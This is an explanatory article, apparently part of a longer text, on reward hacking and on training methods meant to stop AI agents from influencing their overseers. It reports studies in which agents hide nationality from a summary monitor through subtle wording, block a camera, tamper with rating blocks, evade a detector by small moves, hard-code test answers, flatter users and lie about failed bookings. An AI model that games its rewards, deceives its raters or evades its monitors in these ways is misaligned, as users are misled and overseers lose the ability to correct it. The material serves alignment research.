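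The model first summarises the application, and a fixed copy of Gemini Flash deducts up to 1 point if the summary refers to nationality, even indirectly. The model then makes its decision from the summary alone. It earns 1 point if the decision matches the label and loses 1 if it does not. An agent that relies on cash flow can average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

while an agent that uses nationality can average 1. The hack is to get information about nationality past the monitor in the summary and then use it in the decision.

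Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and the one-step agent scored about 0.4. Monitor penalties averaged no more than about 0.002 points for either agent. The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through small differences in how it described the same facts.

A score above 0.4 already suggests that the agent is using nationality, but the researchers also tested this directly. In their data, Welsh applicants usually have better cash flow than English ones, so a difference in how often the agent accepts them doesn't show which of the two caused its decisions. The researchers therefore changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the correct label. If nationality has no effect on the decision, the score should not change. The scores of two idealised agents show what to expect:

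| How the agent decides | Score on original applications | Score with nationality changed |
|---|---|---|
| By cash flow only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| By nationality only | 1 | −1 |

The ordinary agent's score fell sharply after the change, while the one-step agent's stayed about the same. Nationality had therefore influenced the ordinary agent's decisions.

The reward for the decision was enough to make the ordinary agent send a hidden signal, without any pressure from the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, and that this shaped what it tried.

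The researchers also checked whether the hack depended on two steps working together. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the ordinary agent did only slightly better than the untrained copy, so its summaries mainly exploited how Gemini already made decisions. The gap later widened as the agent got better at reading its own summaries and the untrained copy did worse with them. By the end, the agent's advantage over the copy was about half of the agent's reward.

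The one-step agent had a similar advantage, but for a harmless reason. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them than the untrained copy could. A large advantage therefore shows only that the decision step has learned something useful. Only the change of nationality showed which agent was hacking.

### Blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes toward a hole in the corner. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then put both boxes in the hole. Even if this takes all 50 moves, it earns $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ points, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1.

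Most moves on the way to the hole earn only the 0.01 penalty, so a one-step agent needs approval to guide it. The researchers wrote a second reward function for what they wanted, which gave 1 point for the first box and −1 for any other. They worked out the best policy for that function and used it to calculate how promising each position was. The approval was a forecast of the intended reward, which avoids the problem of forecasting a reward the agent can corrupt. However, the designers had to solve the task first, so the experiment can test what the agent does with good approval but not whether a human overseer could supply it.

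The one-step agent learned to push in a single box, while agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers found this using value iteration, which calculates the best move from every position by working backwards. Neural networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, showed the same contrast on average over ten trials of each kind of training.

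One-step training might have worked only because it made the agent less likely to discover the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. With one-step training, it stopped doing so and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. They ran only three trials, all with similar results, but this is the clearest evidence that the way training assigns credit can undo a hack as well as prevent one.

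### How far ahead can the agent plan?

Camera Dropbox also let the researchers vary the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count toward an action. With a horizon of $M$ steps and no discounting, an agent at step $i$ maximises roughly

$$r^I_i + r^I_{i+1} + \dots + r^I_{i+M-1} + r^A,$$

where the approval $r^A$ covers what happens after those steps. Setting $M = 1$ gives one-step approval training, and letting $M$ cover the whole episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. In the diagram, each extra step turns one more later reward into a utility node for the current action, which opens a path through the states that lead to it.

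The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to simulate an overseer with poor foresight. This meant the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, because it had to do more of the planning itself. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do well but too short for it to learn the hack.

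The agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the idea that the short horizon makes the agent safe while approval makes it competent. Noisy approval can also do harm, since random errors will sometimes favour the wrong move.

The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they would have to guess cautiously.

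Planning further ahead does not always earn more points. The researchers built a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best route and collects 91 points, while a two-step agent pursues an early gain and ends with −91. They also warn that the effects of horizons longer than one step are hard to predict, because later rewards influence the agent's later actions, which affect what its current action will earn.

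### When approval depends on what happens

The overseer in the loan task rated the summary without seeing what decision it would lead to. The researchers then tried a method that seems more informative. They had a fixed model make a loan decision based on the summary and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The agent still made its own decision, and they still trained it on one step at a time.

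Hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without mentioning it, and the approval rose as a result. Changing the nationality in the applications confirmed that it was affecting the agent's loan decisions. Training gave the agent no reason to coordinate with its own later self, because the approval for the summary depended on the fixed model's decision and not on the agent's. But the agent could still gain by influencing the fixed model, through the path

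$$a_1 \to s_1 \to \text{fixed model's decision} \to \text{outcome} \to r^A_1.$$

The one-step theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later events to the approval. Calculating approval this way restores such an arrow, so the path criterion again allows an incentive to control the fixed model's decision and its outcome. Because the agent still had a one-step horizon and hacking returned when the path was restored, this experiment supports the diagrams more directly than the main comparisons do.

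*MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They differ in the arrows they add between the agent's action and the approval it receives:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Path from the action to the approval |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how the overseer would finish the task | $a_1 \to s_1 \to$ overseer's forecast $\to r^A_1$ |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | $a_1 \to s_1 \to$ overseer's forecast $\to r^A_1$ |
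| Asks a more powerful predictor | $a_1 \to s_1 \to$ predictor's forecast $\to r^A_1$ |
| Finishes the task, usually in a simulator, and uses the result | $a_1 \to s_1 \to$ overseer's later actions $\to$ outcome $\to r^A_1$ |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | $a_1 \to s_1 \to$ agent's simulated actions $\to$ simulated outcome $\to r^A_1$ |
| Waits for the real outcome and adds up the rewards | $a_1 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to \dots \to r_T \to r^A_1$ |

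If overseers approve only of actions that would help them finish the task themselves, the diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval. This is among the safest options, but it rules out any plan the overseers could not carry out. If they instead forecast how well the agent will do, they can approve plans that they understand but could not execute. This changes what they forecast but not the diagram. The researchers expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

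Delegating the forecast to a research team or a prediction market adds causal arrows into and out of the predictor. The agent may then gain by influencing the predictor, and the overseer has to worry about whether the forecasters care about the right things, as with the traders who bid up the price of a trick.

When the overseer completes the task and uses the result, the agent's work also affects the approval indirectly, by influencing the overseer's later actions and, through them, the outcome. The agent can then gain by setting up a hack and nudging the overseer to finish it unknowingly. The fixed model in the loan experiment played the overseer's role in this way.

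If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, its reward depends on its own simulated actions. With a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because the agent gains nothing from hacks that rely on features the simulator leaves out. Waiting for the real outcome before giving the reward restores all the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning.

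The diagrams show why the options that use outcomes are more dangerous than those that use forecasts, but not why the forecasts are ordered as they are. That order depends on who makes the forecast and what is being forecast. Nobody has yet measured how safety changes along the whole list in a realistic task.

An overseer can still see some consequences safely. To prevent simple mistakes by an agent operating a computer, one participant in the online discussion of *MONA* recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks on a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table, the overseer sees the wrong page and can approve of going back. Showing the result adds no new arrow to the diagram, which already has one from $s_1$ to the approval.

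### A follow-up with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the first minus the second.

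Heath also confirmed the original contrast, using results that Google DeepMind had released rather than a new full-length run. The table compares those results with his best learned approval:

| | Ordinary training | One-step training, ideal approval | One-step training, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

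The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera to score twice, but it mostly failed at the task. Heath tried learned approval models with horizons of one or four steps and training budgets between 768 and 3,072 steps, and none led to much hacking. He ran most configurations only once.

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety. A training step in PPO is normally one move, so 1,536 steps would be only about thirty full-length episodes. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole has little chance of learning to block a camera and push in two boxes. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from, and that longer training could lead to competence or to hacking. The 91.5% comes from full-length training, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would hack after 1,536 steps.

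The learned approval also depended on someone labelling examples of hacking to train a classifier that recognises it. The original method is supposed to do without such labels. Its main attraction is that one-step training should work even if the overseer would not recognise the hack.

### Beyond the toy tasks

Camera Dropbox has only a few boxes and one obvious hack, and the language-model tasks last only two steps. The researchers tried more realistic settings, but ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning was very hard to get working on language models at the time. They have since moved on to other projects and invited others to continue the work, but there has been little direct follow-up.

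They also reported an experiment that failed to produce the hack. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and each was willing to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents a hack in which they took turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, which raised their rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as one-step agents did. The researchers blame the complicated training setup. Because ordinary training didn't produce the hack, the experiment could not test whether one-step training prevents it.

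The researchers chose tasks in which an agent could get more reward by hacking, so the results can't show how much one-step training would reduce useful performance elsewhere. In a task with a reliable reward, an agent that learns only plans its overseer understands may miss better ones. The researchers' example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer probably would not have approved it, but it turned out to be brilliant.

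In early 2025, the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect reward hacking and correct the reward, so the method was not worth the loss of performance. Hacking has since become common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that often hard-code answers to the automated tests of their work or exploit the tests themselves. Some reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and some do so after being told not to.

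One-step training would not necessarily stop these agents. The coding agent in *MONA* sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which takes only one step. The penalty for long programs, rather than one-step training, removed the incentive to do this.

Hacking within a single step is also easy to find in conversation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained language models against a reward model on both single replies and longer conversations. In both settings, the reward model's score kept rising, while performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then fell. The models learned some of the same tricks in both settings, such as asking several questions at once. Crediting each reply separately would not remove a trick that already raises the score of a single reply.

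The protection this method gives therefore depends on how much work counts as one step. The researchers advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. In their coding task, the tests and the program received separate rewards. If a developer instead gave one reward for both, still based on the share of the agent's own tests that the program passed, a one-step agent would have the same reason as an ordinary agent to write easy tests.

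## What can an approval-trained agent still gain by influencing its overseer?

One-step training removes an agent's incentive to influence what happens after the rating. The rating itself still comes from someone who has seen the agent's work and formed an opinion of it. When the tenant marks a draft letter, the path is

$$D \to \text{what the tenant sees} \to \text{what the tenant believes and wants} \to R.$$

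Ward, Everitt and colleagues analyse a path like this in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023). People observe behaviour before they rate it, so the behaviour can change them in ways that lead to more favourable feedback. The overseer's preferences therefore meet the path criterion even if the agent acts once and receives one rating. The same argument applies to the overseer's beliefs. For example, people read a post before deciding whether to like it, and a post that stirs their emotions may get more likes.

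Suppose the tenant rates an honest draft 7 but rates a draft that cites an invented court ruling 9, because the tenant can't look the ruling up. The agent's best policy is to cite the ruling. The rating would drop to 7 if the tenant had the opinion that an honest draft produces, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the tenant's opinion. Now suppose the tenant's sister is a lawyer who spots the fake ruling, so the tenant rates the dishonest draft only 2. The best policy is then to write honestly, but the agent still has the incentive, because the rating would fall from 7 to 2 if the tenant had the opinion that the dishonest draft produces.

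The agent always has a reason to influence what the tenant thinks, and writing a good letter is one way to do so. The path criterion doesn't distinguish informing from deceiving. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that intention, like an incentive, requires a path from the decision through the variable to utility, and the overseer's present state of mind lies on such a path.

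An agent can also gain approval by changing what the overseer wants. A covering note that reminds the tenant of the landlord's insults might make the tenant angry enough to prefer a threatening letter. The tenant would then sincerely rate that letter highly, without having any false beliefs about it.

A longer step gives the agent more room for both kinds of influence. If the tenant gives one mark for a whole conversation, the agent can use its early messages to learn what pleases the tenant and its later ones to provide it. In the diagram, information links run from the tenant's replies to the agent's later messages, and all the messages share credit for the mark. Even a single action can take a long time to play out. In an online exchange with Christiano, a commenter described one that disables the rating terminal, then works for as long as necessary to take it over and enter the maximum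 score. Christiano proposed making each action too small to contain such a plan.

### A helper for the overseer

One way to protect the overseer is to provide a second AI system that looks at the agent's work and gives advice on how to rate it. The helper might point out that a credible summary contains an error, or warn that the agent is trying to manipulate the overseer. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight. It adds a path to the diagram:

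$$D \to \text{helper's advice} \to \text{what the tenant believes} \to R.$$

Ward and colleagues conclude that the helper may make manipulation harder but doesn't remove the incentive, because the path through the overseer is still there. The agent also gains an incentive to deceive the helper, which now lies on a path to the rating too. (The two systems might also collude.)

We can see both effects by giving the tenant a helper that catches the invented ruling with probability $q$. The dishonest draft earns 2 if the helper catches it and 9 if not, for an average of

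$$2q + 9(1-q) = 9 - 7q.$$

This is more than the honest draft's 7 only if $q$ is below 2/7, or about 29%. The honest draft therefore does better if the helper catches half of all invented rulings. But if the agent finds a way to word the citation so that the helper catches it only a quarter of the time, the dishonest draft averages 7.25 and the agent goes back to inventing rulings. The helper has to remain effective even though training rewards the agent for finding such wordings.

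*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about a related design in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. Ward and colleagues leave open whether weaker systems can help people supervise stronger ones.

### Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to score well on it. In this study, each answer received one score, so the whole answer was a single step.

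In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

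They then hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes for each question. They also hired 10 students who knew Python and gave them ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
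|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. When the trained model answered a question wrongly, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from before the training typically failed the first test.

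However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training on the reading task, the model received only the first few hundred words of each passage. They estimate that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. In the diagram, the truth could affect the reward only through the argument, and the model had little to learn except persuasion.

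Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model after giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still saw no hacking. They define hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, so a model that became more persuasive at constant accuracy would not count.

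Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task they found a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators have limited information too, though the original paper doesn't mention this. The human results still show that persuasion learned from a reward model with too little information can work on people who have the passage in front of them, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such persuasion. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question how far models act on it under standard training.

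### Models that pick out the users they can influence

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has often just told the model about their life, whereas a paid evaluator is usually anonymous to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model to earn this kind of user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model toward replies that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down.

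They built four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, users liked agreement. The model learned to agree with even extreme views.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
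- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoyed it if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.

The therapy and political conversations each had only one reply, so one-step training would not have removed the incentive. It might have helped in the advice setting, where the model gained from how the user felt later in the conversation, but only if users rated the first reply before acting on it.

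Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran a version in which only a small share of therapy users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

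To see why such a small group is enough, suppose a thumbs up is worth 1 and a thumbs down −1, gameable users like only encouragement, and everyone else likes only good advice.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$ |
| Encouragement for everyone | $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | $0.98 + 0.02 = 1$ |

Targeting adds only 0.04 to the average, but no other policy reaches 1. It requires the model to have information about the user's character when it decides what to do. Without that information, the model would have to treat everyone alike, and its best policy would be to give good advice. Williams and colleagues point out that anonymous evaluators protect against targeting, because a model can then use only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

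Adding standard safety data to the training did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer users away from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch. This is what one would expect from the incentive to get past a helper. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were gameable.

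The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made them reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training does with gameable feedback, but not how much real feedback is gameable. It also doesn't establish whether longer interactions make the problem worse. Training over as many as ten steps didn't noticeably increase the harm, but the researchers found the training too unstable to learn much from it.

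### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

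OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of feedback when it decided to release the model. It had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased.

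The episode is the best evidence that influence on real users can get into a widely used product, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the new reward contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might correct for flattery that people enjoy now and regret later. But it would also give the model something to gain by influencing the user's later state of mind, which one-step training was supposed to prevent.

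### How strong is the pull?

Since the GPT-4o episode, researchers have tried to measure how much human feedback favours agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares preferred and rejected replies in three collections of human judgements. Preferred replies are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common, and the difference is often largest where agreeing with the user is appropriate. Human feedback can therefore favour agreement in particular situations, but it doesn't teach flattery in general.

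A small preference can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF with unlimited data, in which training maximises reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In that case, the trained model $\pi$ gives reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and agreement earns 0.2 more reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ it agrees 93% of the time. The paper also proposes a correction to the reward and proves that it is the unique optimal one, but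 real training only approximates this ideal.

A model also has to try a trick before training can reward it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained models with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They rigged one judge to accept every answer that wasn't in the final-answer box. One model was exploiting this loophole from step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another, which the researchers had not seeded with this behaviour, had the same incentive but gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A weak or inexperienced model may therefore look honest only because it hasn't yet found out what fools its overseer.

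### Rating an action the agent did not take

In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues propose, the overseer rates an action drawn independently of the one the system carries out. The action carried out can still corrupt the rating, but the rating is credited to the action under review. This prevents an action's effects on the world from influencing the rating that reinforces it. As the flattery example showed, the method is only sure to work if the corruption raises the ratings of all actions equally.

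The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers generated the approval with a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards and did nothing to detect or punish tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

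| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

One-step approval accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. Agents trained with it didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling brought tampering down to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. A second learning algorithm showed a similar but weaker effect, with tampering falling from 26% to 12%. The researchers ran most agents only twice but saw little variation. They also say that the equal-corruption assumption probably doesn't hold in REALab, so the method can sometimes work without it.

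They compared decoupling with a detector that penalised tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was fairly high. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An ordinary agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Training against the detector taught the agent to evade it, much as the booking model got past its filter.

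Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder by requiring them to imagine the results of actions that nobody took. The REALab agents also learned from roughly 100 million steps of simulated approval, far more than people could provide. Uesato and colleagues expect practical systems to have people rate larger actions, such as an instruction that a simpler controller then carries out. But one large action can include a long series of movements that tampers with the rating, which is partly why they think one-step training also needs decoupling.

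The method is less useful for an agent whose actions are messages, because an overseer has to read a persuasive letter to rate it, whereas it can rate "push the block" without anyone pushing the block. The draft with the invented ruling still earns 9 even if the tenant reads it only to review it. The persuasion affects only that draft's rating, so the equal-corruption assumption fails in the cases that matter most for a chatbot.

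### Ignoring changes in what the overseer wants

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take a more general approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into ordinary parts and delicate parts. The delicate parts, which might include a person's political beliefs, are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They then train the agent on a version of its utility that leaves out any effect its action has through the delicate parts.

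To do this, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the delicate state $Z$ would develop if the agent took it. They score every other action $a$ as though $Z$ had developed that way:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy they expect the agent to follow afterwards. In the diagram of this training, no arrow runs from the agent's action to $Z$, so the agent has no incentive to control $Z$.

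In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path by a river. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in whether the person is blocking the way ($Z$), even though it has no reason to cause them.

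We can treat the tenant's anger in the same way. Suppose the tenant, when calm, would give a plain letter 8 and a threatening one 3, but would give the threatening one 9 after reading the covering note about the landlord's insults. If the designers take the plain letter as the default, they score both letters as the calm tenant would, so the threatening one gets 3 and the agent writes the plain one. Ward and colleagues contrast this with penalising an agent for changing someone's preferences, which would give it a reason to stop the person from developing new interests.

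Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals work in a similar way, including decoupled approval and the recommender that earns predicted clicks from a fixed model. They also point out that all of these proposals assume the delicate state is stable, meaning that the agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. Otherwise, removing the incentive doesn't make people safer. In their simulation of a recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Ward and colleagues note that, for the same reason, these objectives don't prevent echo chambers.

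The method also needs a causal model of how the agent's actions change the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can reveal the necessary effects only over a single time step. That exception covers one-step training if each step is a short message, but not if it is a long conversation.

A further difficulty arises when the agent influences the overseer's beliefs. The tenant's rating has to depend on what the tenant thinks of the draft. If the designers held that opinion fixed, every draft would get the same rating and the agent would learn nothing. They would instead have to separate the beliefs that come from reading a good letter from those that come from reading a misleading one, which is the judgement they wanted the overseer to make.

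### An overseer who knows what the agent knows

Deception works only if the overseer doesn't know something. In the booking experiment, users learned what had happened to their booking only from the model. If they could also see the tool's error message, the diagram would have an arrow from the failed booking to the user's beliefs, and a lie would probably earn a thumbs down. The rating would then depend on what happened to the booking as well as on the agent's message.

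Chandna and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that this works. With their newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance without the passages and rose to 72% when both the model and its reward model had the full text, which made being right the easier way to earn reward. Since they gave the text to both models, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better-informed reward model.

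It is harder to inform an overseer when the agent knows things that no document contains. For instance, an agent might realise that a program it wrote has a flaw, while the overseer sees only code that passes the tests. One proposal is to examine the network's internal activity and give feedback on that as well as on the agent's behaviour. Ward and colleagues warn that the agent would then have an incentive to disguise its thoughts. They reach this conclusion by treating the network's internals as the agent's decision, because different feedback would have trained different internals without changing how those internals produce behaviour.

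The tools for this may not be reliable enough yet in any case. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead evaluators through RLHF.

### Approving the agent's thoughts

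Christiano proposed letting approval guide the agent's thinking as well as its actions, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it. To predict which action the overseer will rate highest, the agent has to decide what to calculate, remember and consider. If it instead makes those choices in whatever way best finds a high rating, it has a goal after all, and it may find actions that the overseer mistakenly rates highly.

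Suppose Hugh overrates any letter that quotes a court ruling. An Arthur that searches for the highest rating will eventually discover and exploit this. An Arthur whose thoughts also need approval would first have to consider "find out which kinds of evidence Hugh doesn't check", and Hugh would give that thought a low rating. Hugh still has the same weakness, but this Arthur isn't looking for it. In the diagram, this replaces one large decision with many small ones. Each small decision still has a path through Hugh's beliefs to a rating, but leaves less room for a plan to exploit him.

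Even predicting Hugh's approval takes some computation, so the process has to stop somewhere, and Christiano accepted that the lowest-level operations would simply follow their program. One critic objected that Hugh can also misjudge a thought, so the proposal only moves his errors down a level. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that suggests thoughts, which is what amplification is supposed to achieve. But even a simple process will find something that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

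Christiano himself worried most about whether small steps that Hugh approves of would add up to behaviour that Hugh approves of. He expected that the steps might combine into decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He saw this as an advantage, because Arthur could then do things that Hugh couldn't, but it also means Hugh couldn't check the result by looking at the final action.

The proposal also requires that Hugh can read the agent's thoughts and that those thoughts actually guide the agent. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained therapy models to reason in writing before it replied. When the model encouraged a vulnerable user to do something harmful, it almost always wrote in its reasoning that this was for the user's own good, although training had never rewarded it for written reasoning. An overseer who rated those thoughts one at a time could easily have approved of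 them.

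## Does an imitator have any reason to influence the person it imitates?

An imitation learner is scored on how closely it matches a demonstrator, who can act without seeing what the learner does. Suppose the tenant has written many letters to landlords, and developers train an assistant to write what the tenant would write. The diagram is the one for supervised learning, with the tenant's letter as the label. It has a loss, which training minimizes, in place of the reward, so the utility is the negative of the loss. The only arrow out of the assistant's letter goes directly to the loss, so by the path criterion the assistant could have an incentive to control only the match between the letters.

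Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the tenant writes letter $h$ in some situation, and $q(h)$ the probability that the assistant gives to that letter. The usual loss is $-\log q(h)$ for the letter the tenant actually wrote. Its average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(h)] = \underbrace{-\sum_h p(h)\log p(h)}_{\text{tenant's unpredictability}} + \underbrace{\sum_h p(h)\log\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}}_{\text{assistant's error}}.$$

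The first part is the entropy of the tenant's behaviour. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the assistant's probabilities equal the tenant's. If the tenant writes a friendly letter 70% of the time and a firm one 30% of the time, the entropy is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). An assistant that puts 90% on the friendly letter has an average loss of 0.76, which it can reduce by 0.15 by correcting its probabilities. It could reduce its loss further if the tenant always wrote friendly letters, because the entropy would then be zero. But the tenant has already written the letters, so the assistant cannot change them.

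Under approval training, the tenant gave the draft a 9 because they read the invented court ruling before rating it. An imitator gains nothing by inventing a ruling, because the tenant's own letters don't contain one.

### When the demonstrator responds to the learner

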